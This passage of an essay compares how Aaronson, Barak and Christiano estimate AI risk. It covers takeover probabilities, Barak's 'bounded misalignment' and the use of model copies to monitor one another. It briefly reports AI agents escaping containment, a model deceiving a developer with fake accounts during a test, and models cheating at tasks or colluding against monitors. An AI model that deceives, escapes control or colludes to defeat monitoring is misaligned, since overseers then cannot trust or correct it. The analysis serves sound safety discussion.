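They deliberately gave no probabilities. In *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a question on the prediction site Metaculus, 245 forecasters later gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%, which leaves about a quarter for the rest.

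Aaronson and Barak took the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that depend on P versus NP and the main open questions in cryptography. The real world is already one of Impagliazzo's five, and mathematicians could prove which. Proofs can't settle which AI scenario will happen, because Futurama and AI-Dystopia have the same technology and differ only in laws, politics and who controls the machines. A theorem about AI could at most help to separate Singularia from Paperclipalypse.

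Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an AI wouldn't need to be fixated on one strange goal to cause extinction. He argued that an AI with a thousand small desires would be just as deadly if a few of them required using up the nearby galaxies and none required happy humans. Barak replied that goals this greedy are unusual. Humans have learned to conserve species partly because they can't predict what they will need, and he thinks the future is uncertain enough to give even a superintelligence the same reason. But that is a stronger reason to preserve the human species than to keep people alive, because an AI could keep its options open by storing some human DNA.

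In a comment on Aaronson's March essay, Barak had doubted that an AI could pretend to be harmless until the perfect moment to strike, because AIs don't do anything perfectly. He added that image classifiers were still making embarrassing mistakes a decade after the breakthrough in image recognition. These are reasons a machine learning researcher would give, and neither relies on a theorem.

### Aaronson's alarm

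Aaronson had worked on AI safety for more than three years when he admitted, in his October 2025 talk, that he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do about it. He didn't say whether this made him more worried. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, remarks to MIT students that he posted later, he said that his friends who are terrified of AI are "probably correct to be terrified". He still thought that some possible outcomes were extremely good, and compared an aligned superintelligence to a god who finally answers prayers.

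In September 2026, Aaronson recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that sceptical computer scientists twenty years earlier used to say they would start to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and when AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the seven Millennium Problems. Both had now happened. An OpenAI model, building on work by human mathematicians, had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Aaronson described his view as the sceptics' position of 2006, honestly updated, and wrote it out as three lines of the letter A.

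Aaronson also wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. He still sees enormous uncertainty about how things will turn out, so this admission doesn't mean he accepts Yudkowsky's 99% estimate.

The two events are close to the ones he had named to Filan more than three years earlier, so he didn't invent the criteria afterwards to fit his mood. But one of his criteria was an AI that deceived people for its own purposes, and the model that used fake accounts against a real developer, in the incident described earlier, was carrying out a task in a test. No one had agreed in advance which mathematical achievements would be dangerous, either. In *Five Worlds*, AI proves hard theorems even in Futurama, so the solution of Navier–Stokes counts against AI-Fizzle but doesn't show which of the other worlds is coming.

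The escapes also match Aaronson's hopes in one respect. In 2022 he expected clumsy attempts to come before competent ones and give people time to respond, though the benefit depends on how they use that time.

His profession may have made the news more vivid. He no longer expects anyone to need him to prove another theorem, and he doesn't know what careers to suggest to his graduate students. But these are effects of AI on his work, not evidence that his research shaped his view of AI. Years without a systematic theory may already have made him gloomier. The timing is consistent with that, but equally consistent with his own explanation.

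### Barak

Barak has been more consistent. He has posted essays since November 2022, starting with one he co-wrote, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. In *Six thoughts on AI safety*, Barak (2025) argued that safety won't solve itself, that an AI scientist won't solve it either, that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, and that interpretability isn't crucial for alignment. Christiano, whose plan depends on explaining how networks work internally, would dispute the last claim, and so would Aaronson.

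By 2026 Barak was on OpenAI's alignment team. That March, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a post on his blog Windows on Theory, he wrote that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. He doesn't believe alignment is missing "one clever idea", and expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments and from finding ways to turn more computing power into honesty and better monitoring.

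Barak is most encouraged that current models show little sign of scheming or of colluding with one another. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on Windows on Theory in July 2026, he called this "bounded misalignment". By this he means that a model may cheat at a task, or break obvious rules to complete it, but doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working on something else. Developers can therefore use one copy of a model to watch another. In a forum comment, Barak contrasts this with asking a student to supervise his twin brother's exam, which no professor would do.

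Extra monitors, like combined safety methods, help only if they fail independently. Ten independent monitors that each miss half of all violations will together miss only about one in a thousand. But adding more won't help if they share a secret goal with the model they are watching.

Verifiers in interactive proofs repeat weak checks for the same reason, so Barak's training may well explain why he sees the lack of collusion as so important. But no theorem supports the premise, which is an observation about present models. Independence is a strong assumption for copies that share weights, although Barak suggests varying their prompts. The observation also depends on tests and monitoring, and models increasingly recognise tests. Barak warns that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

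Barak takes one policy argument directly from the theory of computation. Some people want a treaty to pause the training of new models while companies go on running the old ones. Barak points out that a developer might be able to disguise training as ordinary use, because any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation. He still wants research on how to verify a pause.

Barak calls himself an optimist and thinks a good outcome is more likely than not. If things go badly, he expects a "hot mess" with no single cause. In one of his examples, voters blame AI for job losses, and data centre construction slows. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government restricts the best models to AI laboratories and national security uses. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first. A better watermark or debate protocol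 would do little about most of these steps, though Barak thinks safer AI would make the whole period less volatile.

Barak is less sure about AI that helps to build its successors. He thinks misalignment will either grow or shrink over time, since it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed constant. For example, after twenty generations, about an eighth of it would be left if it fell by 10% each generation, and there would be almost seven times as much if it rose by 10%. He believes that developers can make it shrink through "execution and investment rather than new discoveries". If he is right, safety doesn't depend on solving any of the problems in the earlier sections.

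### Christiano's numbers

Christiano is the only one of the three to have published a detailed set of estimates. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out the ones he gave in 2023:

- He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. This was made up of 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AI that those systems build.
- He gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. A takeover would be the cause in 11 of those 20 percentage points, and something else, such as a more destructive war, in the other 9.
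- He gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within the same ten years. Takeover accounts for 22 points and deaths from other causes for 9, which leaves 15 for everything else.

The last figure is compatible with being an "optimist" in Barak's sense. If the chance of ruining the future is 46%, a good outcome is still more likely than not, which is all that Barak claims. The two theorists may still disagree a good deal about takeover.

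In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. His reason is that these methods could all fail together. Training might always produce models that pursue whatever gets rewarded, however developers adjust it, and people might become unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Better tests would then reveal the problem without fixing it. He also doubts that anyone could delay uncontrollable AI for as long as four years.

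One reader objected that existing methods don't properly align even today's models, so it made no sense to ask whether they would keep working. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. By that standard the methods still work, and he thinks developers could push them much further.

He says that his probability of an AI takeover is also about 20–30%, but that this is partly a coincidence. The methods could be good enough in principle and developers could still apply them badly. Or the methods could break down, and people could find new ones or agree not to build the dangerous systems. To see how the numbers can fit together, suppose that the methods break down with probability 25% and that half of those cases end in takeover. Suppose also that a tenth of the other cases end in takeover because of poor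 implementation. The total is then

$$0.25\times0.5+0.75\times0.1=0.125+0.075=20\%.$$

Christiano thinks that if his Center reaches its most ambitious goals (the 10% chance mentioned earlier), the risk of takeover will fall by a lot. Even so, he expects the Center's work over the next few years to lower the risk only by something like 20% to 19.6%. This is less odd than it looks. In the example, a complete success could remove at most the 12.5 points that come from methods breaking down. The Center might also have succeeded later without the extra work now. If that work raises the chance of success by 3.2 percentage points, it lowers the total risk by $0.032\times12.5=0.4$ points, which is Christiano's figure. (The breakdown is only an illustration, and he also counts some smaller benefits.)

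He is therefore making a bet that will probably fail, but he thinks few other options are as good. He describes the Center's approach as the most promising backup plan if ordinary methods stop working. He also gives one of the main arguments against it, which is that ordinary methods may well scale, in which case the danger lies in applying them badly and more people should work on preventing that.

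Christiano gives a 70–80% chance that existing methods don't break down, and in those cases he would agree with Barak that execution matters most. They disagree about the remaining cases, where Christiano thinks extra effort on existing methods might achieve nothing.

### Does the research move the estimate?

Christiano is working on a replacement for current methods because he thinks there is a substantial chance they will fail. There is little sign that this research has changed his estimate of the risk. He put the probability of AI takeover at 22% in 2023 and puts it at around 20–30% now, even though the Center published its work on backdoors, rare outputs and random networks in between. Good research results may have been offset by bad news from elsewhere, but his explanation of the current figure doesn't depend on any of the Center's results.

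Barak's case is nearly the reverse, because research does support his optimism, but it is experimental research on how models behave. If experiments showed that copies of a model collude, he would lose his main reason for hope. His argument does not use his best-known theorem on AI safety, that strong watermarks are impossible.

Aaronson's views on AI risk seem mostly separate from his research. He joined the field when he thought he could make progress in it, and at the time he put the chance that the AI race would cause extinction at only about 2%. He became alarmed because of what AI systems did. Irving's distrust of extrapolating from today's models puts him closer to Christiano.

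A clearer test would be for a theorist to publish risk estimates before and after an important result. Christiano may soon be able to do this, if the Center's approach fails as quickly as he thinks it might. But failure could change his estimate too little to notice. In the example above, success has a 10% chance and would remove 12.5 points of risk. News of success would therefore lower his estimate by about 11 points, while news of failure would raise it by only about one.
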